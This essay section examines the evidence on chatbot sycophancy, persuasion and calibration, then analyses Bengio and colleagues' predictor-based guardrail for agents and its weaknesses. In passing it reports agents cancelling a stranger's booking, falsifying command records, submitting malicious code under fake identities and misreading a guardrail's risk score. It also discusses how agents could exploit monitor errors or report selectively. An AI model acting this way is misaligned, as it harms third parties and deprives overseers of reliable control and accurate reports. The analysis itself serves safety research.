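*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from chat assistants that offered forecasts. The researchers asked 991 people to predict six quantities more than five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the methods of expert forecasters. A second group used a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). The control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

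Compared with the control group, prediction errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. The biased assistant did better only because of a single question about Bitcoin's computing power. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the biased one.

It is surprising that the biased assistant helped at all. When the researchers asked it directly to forecast the number of arrivals by sea, its answer was 471% too high. Yet its users' errors on that question were about as large as the control group's. The users may have discounted the forecast, or the control group may have guessed just as badly without one.

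The participants could discuss an explicit forecast, as users of a predictor-based assistant would. But the control group lacked the forecast, the discussion and the stronger model, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The forecast alone, without any discussion, might have helped just as much.

### Longer explanations and false confidence

In both experiments, people had to decide how far to trust a model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how a model's prose affects that judgment. The researchers showed 301 people a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants read the model's explanation but never saw its internal probability for the answer.

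One measure was how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, with 0.5 being chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the default explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

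Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. Longer explanations raised it without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 at this with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 with a single sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and the model's confidence.

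A conversational layer could have the same effect on how users read a predictor's number. If a user reads "60% likely" followed by three paragraphs of reasons, they may act as if the chance were 80%, even though the 60% already reflects those reasons.

The study also gives some support for wording answers to reflect the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the effect of length depends on readers as much as on models.

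### Flattery compared with criticism

Participants in these experiments had little reason to hope for a particular answer, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly usually hopes for one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often models take the user's side and how this affects people.

They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the replies that took a clear position endorsed the user's actions:

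- On general requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.
- On posts to a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.
- On statements describing harmful acts, including deception and lawbreaking, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as AI affirming users "49% more often" than humans. That figure appears to be the average of these three, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

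They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts.

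Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People still rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

Whether the replies were warm or machine-like had no significant effect on how participants judged the conflict, so a dry style wouldn't protect users from a conversational layer that endorses whatever they did. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. A company could truthfully advertise that its assistant's probabilities come from an impartial predictor, and if the conversational layer flattered users, that reputation might make the flattery more convincing. The evidence is only suggestive, because Cheng and colleagues measured how objective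 the adviser seemed but did not control it.

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether flattery left people worse off than no advice would have. Cheng and colleagues also had trouble creating a neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. Users might also read agreement into an assistant's answer to a single factual question, even if it doesn't comment on their conduct.

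### Flattery compared with no conversation

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing control group. Each of the 1,500 participants completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made a final choice either without a chat or after chatting with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

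The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. But on average it still moved people away from their leanings. The choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

Few experts expected this result. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings. The result probably arose because even flattering replies contained useful facts and counterarguments that participants had overlooked.

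Flattery still had a drawback, since the more sycophantic chatbot moved people less from their starting positions than the ordinary one did. But it didn't make their choices significantly more extreme than having no chat did.

Both studies found that more flattery keeps people closer to what they already thought. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that criticizes the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI at all. The topics also differed, and people may find it easier to change their minds about an investment task than about a fight with a friend. The findings also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, perhaps because it flattered far more than a typical commercial model.

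The most useful baseline for a product built on a predictor would be showing people the number alone. An ordinary chatbot can flatter people and still improve their decisions because it also gives them new information. If the number already supplies most of that information, a flattering conversation about it has less room to improve their decisions.

### Conversation as a tool of persuasion

The company that runs an assistant may want it to move users toward the company's own goal instead of agreeing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models tried to persuade people in the UK to adopt a given political position, through either a conversation or a single written message. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points more through conversation than through the message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or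 52%.

These figures imply that a message moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, so the written argument alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. This is the most direct measurement of what interaction adds to a text, but both the message and the conversation were designed to persuade, and neither gave only a probability.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a skilled person. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

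Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It normally replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants also rarely noticed falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

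A predictor could remove many of the false claims, which would help readers who can't spot them. But a layer could still fill a conversation with true claims that all favor one side. The experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the effect, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the replies.

In a test with real money, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

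When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had no detectable effect on donations when participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months after the first. An effect that fades can still matter if the person has already invested their savings or stopped taking a drug.

### Purpose and instructions

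An assistant doesn't have these effects just because it talks about politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for one side with models that simply gave information. The instructions sharply increased persuasion, while the purely informative conversations had no detectable effect.

How persuasive a conversation is also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 responses or participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

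Purely informative conversations had no detectable effect. This is reassuring about assistants whose operators have no side to argue, but less so for a user who asks whether to take a migraine drug, because that user may have no firm opinion and may decide the same day.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure what conversation adds by randomly assigning people to four groups. For the houseplant business, the first group would see "10%". The second would read the fixed sentence "There is a 10% chance that this business will be profitable within three years." The third would discuss the business freely with a language model that had received the same 10%. The fourth would get no prediction, to show what people believe without one.

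Researchers could run the experiment without a finished Scientist AI, using a well-calibrated statistical model and old cases with known outcomes, such as loan records. They would need to give the language model no information about the outcome other than the statistical model's probability, and check the transcripts to see whether it reported that probability correctly.

Participants would state their own probability before and after seeing the prediction. Let p be the model's probability and u the participant's final estimate. Let h be +1 if the participant hopes the event will happen and −1 if they hope it won't. The average of

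h(u − p)

shows how far people end up on the hopeful side of the prediction. Some wishful thinking will appear even with a bare number, so the test for flattery is whether the average is higher after a conversation.

In an invented example, a model gives a business a 10% chance of success. Among people who hope it succeeds, the final estimates are 25% in the group given the number, 28% in the group given the fixed sentence and 40% in the group given the conversation. The number group is already 15 percentage points above the model's estimate, and the conversation adds another 15.

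Moving away from the model's number isn't always a mistake. A founder may know about a signed contract that the model doesn't, and a good conversation could help them take it into account. The researchers should therefore also score the final estimates against what happened. The Brier score does this with (u − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If 10% of the businesses succeed and everyone in a group gives the same estimate u, the group's average score is

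0.10(1 − u)² + 0.90u² = (u − 0.10)² + 0.09.

This gives 0.11 for the number group and 0.18 for the conversation group, so in this example the conversation made people's estimates worse. If it had helped founders work out which businesses would succeed, their estimates would have been higher for the businesses that succeeded than for those that failed, and the score could have been lower than 0.11.

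The experiment would need a realistic number of participants. If final estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 between two groups at the 5% significance level. Participants should also make a choice with money at stake, since a change in belief doesn't always change a decision.

Further groups could separate the possible causes. Limiting the length of replies would test whether more text raises confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest. Keeping the number on screen throughout the chat would test whether people forget it. The language model could have a sales target in one group and neutral instructions in another. Comparing the two would measure the operator's influence, and the neutral group would show how much the model flatters people without being told to.

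## The predictor as a guardrail for agents and chatbots

The predictor can also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary chatbot or AI agent by estimating how likely each proposed reply or action is to cause harm. LawZero plans to offer this guardrail first. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that could attach to existing models. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the honest AI meant for this job was still being built.

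Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies now monitor their agents in two ways. Some use a small neural network trained to recognize particular harms, but a more capable agent could find gaps in it. Others use a full language model, which is more capable but may not be honest. An honest predictor would be easier to trust, though it could still be less capable than the agent it checks.

### One decision

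Take the user who stopped their blood pressure pills. A chatbot drafts the reply "You feel great, so you clearly made the right call." The designers have told the scaffold to guard against a harm, H, which here is "the user has a stroke within the next year". The check has four steps (the probabilities are invented):

1. The scaffold asks for the probability of H if it sends the draft. The predictor returns 0.004.
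2. The scaffold asks for the probability of H if it withholds the draft. The predictor returns 0.001.
3. The scaffold converts both numbers to log-odds and subtracts.
4. If the rise is at or above a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the draft. Otherwise it sends it.

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues writes the rise as

max(0, logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)),

where logit means log-odds and c is the context, which can include the earlier conversation. For this draft, the rise is

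ln(0.004/0.996) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −5.52 + 6.91 = 1.39.

With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold withholds the draft. The paper defines the rule for a predictor that releases a number, but the same comparison works for a chatbot's reply or an agent's action.

Log-odds make the rule strict about rare harms. A threshold of 0.5 lets the odds of H grow by a factor of up to about 1.65, which allows very different increases depending on the starting risk:

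| Risk if withheld | Highest risk the rule allows if released | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.165% | 0.065 |
| 1% | 1.64% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |

The rule therefore blocks a reply that raises a user's risk from 0.1% to 0.4%, but allows one that raises another user's risk from 20% to 29%. The second reply does far more expected harm, and to someone already in danger. Designers could also limit the increase in percentage points. A ceiling on total risk would work less well, because it would block every reply to a high-risk user, including helpful ones.

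The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. For example, a user in crisis might have a 2% risk of serious harm if the chatbot says nothing, 2% if it sends a vague reply and 0.5% if it sends a good one. The vague reply passes because it is no riskier than silence, and the guardrail, which only filters out bad proposals, doesn't search for the better reply.

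### Choosing the harm and the threshold

Designers choose both H and the threshold. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people should make, and don't try to settle it. They suggest that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their examples of harm are severe: an AI system escaping human oversight, one actor accumulating too much power, and a chatbot damaging many users' mental health.

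Everyday harms can fall outside such a list. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the waitlist. The man asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. A guardrail against deaths and cyberattacks on infrastructure would have allowed the cancellation, however accurate its probabilities were.

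The wording of H matters too. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a severe crisis, and a reply raises one user's risk to 0.4%. If H is "this user has a severe crisis", the rise is 1.39. If H is "at least one user has a severe crisis", the probability goes from 63.2% to 63.3%, and the rise is only 0.005. A guardrail that used only the collective version would miss the danger to the individual.

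A safety rule written in natural language can also be read in more than one way. In the February 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail generates several plausible readings of a rule, then estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them. If a rule against "damaging the user's finances" could cover risky investments as well as fraud, the guardrail would include both readings in its estimate. This is more cautious than using only the most likely reading.

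A guardrail against catastrophe blocks flattery only if the flattery raises the probability of a listed harm, so a chatbot can flatter everyone while the guardrail works as intended. The praise for stopping the pills was dangerous because the user might stay off them. Saying "I love this!" about the houseplant business has almost no effect on the probability of death, serious injury or crime, so the scaffold sends it.

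Designers could list a misleading impression as a harm. For the houseplant business, H could be the proposition, introduced earlier, that the user would put the chance of success above 20% after reading the draft. The table uses an assumed probability of 0.50 for H if the chatbot does not reply.

| Draft | Probability of H | Rise compared with silence | Rise compared with the plain draft |
|---|---|---|---|
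| Plain | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopeful | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Flattering | 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.48 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold catches the flattering draft but misses the hopeful one if it compares each draft with sending no reply. Many founders are already too optimistic, so a reply can leave them badly misinformed without misinforming them much more than they already were. To catch the hopeful draft, the scaffold has to compare it with the plain one.

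### Average risk and the worst plausible case

The predictor's harm estimate averages over many theories of how the world works, so it can be low even when one plausible theory predicts disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the theoretical forerunner of the guardrail.

They compare the method to consulting a committee of wise people who hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which member is right, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method ignores those that fit the evidence too poorly.

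Suppose four theories give these probabilities of harm for a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is correct | Probability of harm if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.03. With a limit of 0.1, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action.

The cautious rule goes down the list from the most probable theory, keeping each theory whose probability is at least a fraction, a, of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. (This fraction is α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the log-odds threshold.) With a = 0.05, the rule keeps A, B and C. The highest harm probability among them is 0.20, so the guardrail blocks the action. With a = 0.1, the rule drops C, which lowers the highest harm probability to 0.01, and the guardrail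 allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds this maximum, however long the system runs. The proof requires *a* to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the correct theory. If that prior is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, *a* must be below 0.00005. The guardrail would then have to consider very unlikely theories, some of which may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions.

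The researchers tested the idea in a simulated game with ten possible actions per turn. The agent learned from its rewards which actions earned the most, but the game ended in an explosion if any reward exceeded a limit. The actions with the highest rewards were therefore the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for several guardrails and settings.

When *a* was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely blew up but earned little. When *a* was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average. The extra caution therefore had no clear advantage in this game, where the possible theories were simple and always included the correct one.

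The guardrail in the July 2026 paper compares the predictor's average with a threshold that designers set conservatively to allow for errors. This avoids searching for the worst plausible theory, which the 2024 paper lists as an unsolved problem for large systems. But a reply can pass even if it is very dangerous according to a minority of plausible theories.

The 2024 paper also distinguishes between harm that occurs and harm that somebody records. As long as records are accurate, the data fit both "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm", so more data can't show which one a predictor has learned to forecast. If a chatbot's guardrail had learned to predict reported crises, it could assign a low probability of harm to a reply that discouraged the user from telling anyone. A cautious guardrail could keep both interpretations and block actions that are harmful under either one.

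### From one reply to a long conversation

One guardrail in the game used the true probability of an explosion for every action. When it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, the agent still blew up often, because the rule checked only one turn at a time. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

A chatbot can accumulate risk in the same way. Suppose a user has a 0.1% risk of a severe mental-health crisis, and each reply from an overly agreeable chatbot raises the log-odds by 0.02. One reply takes the risk from 0.1% to 0.102%, far below a threshold of 0.5. If the effects of 200 replies add up, the log-odds become

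ln(0.001/0.999) + 200 × 0.02 = −6.91 + 4 = −2.91,

which is a risk of about 5%.

The scaffold never detects this rise because each check starts from the current state of the conversation. At the 150th reply, the predictor gives a risk of 1.93% if the scaffold withholds the reply and 1.97% if it sends it. Both numbers are accurate, but they include the risk added by the first 149 replies.

The effects of a chatbot's replies don't always accumulate. Some fade, as the persuasive effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did over several months, and a later reply may repair the damage from an earlier one. Others may reinforce each other, for example if each reply makes the user more dependent on the chatbot. A guardrail that checks each reply separately can't distinguish these cases.

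In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor using a limit, A_safe, that applies to the whole deployment. The log-odds of H may be at most A_safe higher when the guarded system runs as planned than when it withholds every answer. If A_safe is 1, the 200 replies would break the limit, because together they raise the log-odds by 4.

The paper doesn't say how to stay within this limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, even with a perfect predictor. Their safety argument requires the whole-deployment limit to hold for the ideal posterior, and they say that developers must check or assume this for each harm and each deployment. They mention several ways to share out the permitted risk, but leave the details to future work:

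- **A fixed allowance per reply.** If the total is 1 and a conversation has at most 200 replies, each could add 0.005. At a starting risk of 0.1%, the predictor would then have to distinguish 0.1% from 0.1005%.
- **A running total.** The scaffold adds up the increases as they happen. Fifty replies that each add 0.02 would use up the allowance, and the scaffold would have to block any further reply that adds risk.
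- **A total that resets.** Each conversation or day starts with a new allowance. A user who used up an allowance of 1 every day would reach a total rise of 4 on the fourth day.

All three depend on knowing how the effects of separate replies combine. A stricter limit reduces the permitted risk, but it also makes more predictors count as dangerous, so the theorem may give weaker assurance that training has avoided them.

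### The mental-health chatbot example

Bengio and colleagues use a mental-health chatbot to show why they expect dangerous predictors to be rare. They argue that severely damaging the mental health of many initially healthy users would take many replies over a long period, each making a user more vulnerable, and that the guardrail would have to misjudge those replies as safe.

They imagine 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users, making 10,000 turns in total. Suppose that among predictors with a similar training loss, 1% would make the dangerous error on any particular turn. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be

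0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues describe this as a heuristic with an illustrative error rate. Their theorem uses the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, rather than assuming independence. Nobody has measured that share.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same neural network judges every turn. Suppose one predictor in a million has failed to learn that encouraging people to cut off their friends can harm them. If the chatbot does this with every user, that predictor could make the same mistake on all 10,000 turns. The share of dangerous predictors would then be at least one in a million, which is still small but vastly larger than 10^−20,000.

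Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. An error that affects so many questions should increase the predictor's training loss, provided that training includes enough questions about harm, which they require. Further training could then correct the error. But if the data contain too little evidence about isolation, the posterior may be wrong too, and training would not correct the error. In an appendix, they also concede that the argument that dangerous errors are rare can fail if those errors barely affect the training loss.

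The example also wrongly assumes that users can come to harm only if the guardrail makes a mistake. In the 200-reply conversation, the guardrail correctly rates each reply as below the threshold, but the risk still rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

### The agent's reasons as evidence

To judge a proposed action, the predictor needs information about the situation, and the agent often has the most. The agent may explain what it wants to do, why, and which precautions it has taken. This explanation becomes part of the predictor's context, so persuasive text can affect the guardrail even though the guardrail only outputs probabilities.

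The remedy is the same as for a user's beliefs: the scaffold should record the explanation as something the agent said.

Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor could estimate how likely the patch is to fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Suppose the agent outputs "All tests passed", and let H be "the service goes down this week". If the scaffold withholds the patch, the probability of H is 0.002. Installing the patch leaves the probability at 0.002 if the patch has passed its tests, but raises it to 0.05 if it hasn't.

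If the scaffold enters this claim as fact, the probability of H is 0.002 whether or not it installs the patch. The rise is zero, and the patch goes ahead. If the scaffold records only that the agent made the claim, the predictor has to judge whether it is true. Suppose such claims are true 90% of the time. The risk from installing the patch is then

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068.

This raises the log-odds by about 1.23, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the patch.

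The scaffold could then run the tests itself. The results are program output, so they belong in factual syntax, and a pass would bring the risk back down to 0.002. The results have to come from software the agent can't alter. Lu and Bengio report that in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents developed ways to falsify the records of their own commands, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

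Attribution doesn't protect against selective reporting. An agent might truthfully list five tests that passed and leave out the one it never ran. The context should therefore include the fact that the agent chose what to report, and the scaffold should ask directly about important omissions.

The patch example also shows why considering only one harm is not enough, since blocking the patch avoids an outage but leaves the vulnerability open to attackers. Lu and Bengio want the deployment layer to account for benefits, harms and uncertainty together. It could then approve the action, add restrictions, request a revised plan, switch to a safe fallback or refer the decision to a person.

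### Approval by a human reviewer

A human reviewer may read the agent's explanation of the patch along with the predictor's numbers. A fluent explanation can make a risk of 0.0068 seem unimportant, or convince the reviewer that the tests were thorough. Even if the scaffold labels the explanation as the agent's claim, the reviewer may not discount it as a good predictor would. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could discuss a model's verdict with GPT-4 were much less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who saw only the verdict.

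Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project. The agent created fake identities to make the change seem independently supported, and kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept the code after someone had identified it as harmful. The institute had given the agent internet access and turned off cybersecurity safeguards to measure its full abilities, so the case doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

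Designers can include this kind of influence in H. Bengio and colleagues classify persuading operators to disable monitoring as an escape from human oversight. For the patch, the scaffold could submit the proposition "the reviewer would approve this patch after reading the explanation but reject it after reading the full test results". A high probability would be a reason to show the reviewer the test results first.

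### What the agent learns from the guardrail

A guardrail can also send text back to the agent. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail built from a language model with special instructions. The guardrail receives the user's request, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short written reason, and the agent proposes another action.

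Explaining a refusal can help the agent find a safe way to finish the task, but whoever writes the explanation can also steer the agent. If the scaffold had a language model explain the predictor's numbers, that model could exaggerate a risk or suggest a poor alternative.

Even a risk score can mislead an agent that reads too much into it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. Before filing a dispute, the agent consulted a guardrail that forecasts risk. The guardrail returned a risk score of 0.0 but also advised finding a safer next action. The agent concluded that "all conditions for the protocol are satisfied" and went ahead with its original plan.

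The score didn't support that conclusion. The guardrail had forecast no risk, but the agent took this as confirmation that the appeal met the procedural requirements. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. The guardrail also wasn't the kind of predictor LawZero proposes, but a better predictor wouldn't prevent the misunderstanding. The scaffold could reduce the danger by asking separately whether each requirement has been met, and by not showing the agent its harm score.

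### Agents that find the guardrail's errors

Every guardrail makes some mistakes, and an agent optimized against a fixed guardrail may learn to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Honesty doesn't prevent this, because an honest predictor can still be wrong. The 2024 paper lists the problem as unsolved. In their February 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially with an agent that hides its goals.

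One response Bengio offered in his interview with 80,000 Hours is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is. If it gives a harm probability of 0.001 but can't rule out 0.05, the scaffold can reject the action. A related precaution in the February 2025 proposal is to reject questions based on nearly impossible premises, since the predictor's answers to them are the least reliable.

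These measures work if the predictor can identify when it is likely to be wrong. An agent could still benefit from the predictor's confident errors, and the reliability estimates can be mistaken.

Bengio's other response is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as parts of the same neural network. Developers could then limit how strongly the agent is optimized where the guardrail is uncertain. He considers the fully adversarial case "hopeless", in which someone builds an agent specifically to defeat the guardrail.

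The first product LawZero plans to offer is a guardrail that attaches to another company's model. Joint training isn't available for this product because the guardrail checks an agent that LawZero didn't train. Bengio presents this version as a way to reduce risk and gain time while researchers develop a safer kind of agent.

Bengio expects the guardrail to need less computing power than a general-purpose agent because it specializes in predicting harm, but he also warns that a capable agent could defeat a less capable monitor. Nobody has tested how much more capable an agent can be than this kind of predictor before the guardrail fails.

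For this reason, Lu and Bengio combine the predictor with other controls, including restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't influence. Some of these controls work even when the harm estimate is wrong. If the gym's booking system had checked who owned each reservation, the agent could not have canceled a stranger's place, whatever probability of harm a guardrail had given.

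## Agents built from probability queries

A guardrail checks actions that another AI proposes. A scaffold can also use the predictor to choose actions, which takes only a few lines of code.

### A loop around the predictor

Let g be a goal written as a proposition, such as "the user has a dentist's appointment this week". The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It asks the generator for a list of possible actions.
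2. For each action a, it asks the predictor for Q(g | x, do(a)), the probability of reaching the goal if the scaffold takes that action.
3. It takes the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the context x and returns to step 1.

The notation do(a) marks the action as an outside intervention. Without it, the predictor would treat the action as evidence. For example, people who phone a dentist are often in pain, and dentists see urgent cases quickly, so a call is evidence that the caller will get an appointment soon. But a call made by software doesn't make the user's case any more urgent, so the predictor would overestimate the chance of an early appointment.

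Suppose the predictor gives booking on the practice's website a probability of 0.7, phoning 0.6 and emailing 0.2. All the numbers in this section's examples are invented. The scaffold tries the website and finds no free slots. With that result added to the context, the predictor gives the website 0.02, phoning 0.5, emailing 0.1 and a new suggestion, trying another practice, 0.65. The scaffold then tries the other practice. To an onlooker, the software would appear to be pursuing an appointment and working around an obstacle, but the predictor has only output seven probabilities.

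In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned of this conversion as a misuse to be prevented through guardrails, security measures and law. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues are more open to it and accept that a scaffold can make the whole system an agent. They place searching, experimenting and using tools in the scaffold, in answer to the worry that useful AI has to do these things. The goals are then in code that people can read instead of in learned weights.

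Bengio and colleagues set conditions on tool use. A search or database lookup should aim to make the answer to the current query more accurate, and its results should be contextualized before they reach the predictor, which should receive them only as context. If developers train a component to choose which tools to call, they should reward it for better predictions, not for effects in the world. An agent that books appointments goes beyond these conditions, and Bengio and colleagues leave its design to later work.

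### Three replies to a hopeful user

Every reply in a chat is an action, so the same loop can choose replies. Suppose a user plans to quit a teaching job and live off a podcast. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.10 to "the podcast covers the user's rent within two years", and the generator produces three replies. For each reply, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the user will rate it highly and the probability that it will leave the user overconfident, which here means putting the chance of covering rent above 30%.

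| Reply | User rates it highly | User is left overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering: "You have a real gift, and audiences always find voices like yours." | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Encouraging: "It's a crowded field, but people with your energy do break through." | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Plain: "There is about a 10% chance that the podcast covers your rent within two years." | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A scaffold that maximizes ratings sends the flattering reply. If 1,000 such users receive it, about 800 will rate it highly and about 700 will overestimate their chances, as the predictor accurately forecast. Compared with the plain reply, the flattering one gives the company about 300 more high ratings and leads about 600 more people to overestimate their chances.

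Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies to how developers train the predictor, and that training may have been flawless. The ratings come in later, in the line of code that ranks the replies.

Now suppose the scaffold must discard any reply with more than a 0.2 probability of leaving the user overconfident. Only the plain reply survives. If the limit is 0.5, the encouraging reply passes as well and wins on ratings. Designers could also subtract a penalty instead of setting a limit, and rank the replies by

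P(high rating) − λ × P(overconfident).

The scaffold picks the flattering reply if λ is below 1/3, the encouraging one if λ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the plain one if λ is higher. The predictor is the same in all three cases, so the amount of flattery users receive depends on λ, a number in the scaffold.

A limit gets less reliable as the list of candidates grows. Suppose the predictor underestimates the risk of overconfidence for 2% of flattering drafts so badly that they pass the limit of 0.2. If the list contains one flattering draft, the limit fails 2% of the time. If it contains 100 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The scaffold will then probably send it, because flattering drafts have the highest predicted ratings.

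### Chosen flattery and imitated flattery

The flattery in this example comes from the selection rule, whereas imitated flattery comes from the candidates, when the generator produces what a friend or an existing assistant would write. Removing one kind doesn't remove the other.

Suppose a generator that imitates friends writes the flattering reply 60% of the time, the encouraging one 30% and the plain one 10%. For a more neutral generator, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The table shows the probability that the user ends up overconfident under two selection rules.

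| Generator | Scaffold sends a random draft | Scaffold sends the best-rated of 20 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates friends | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Mostly plain | 0.25 | 0.66 |

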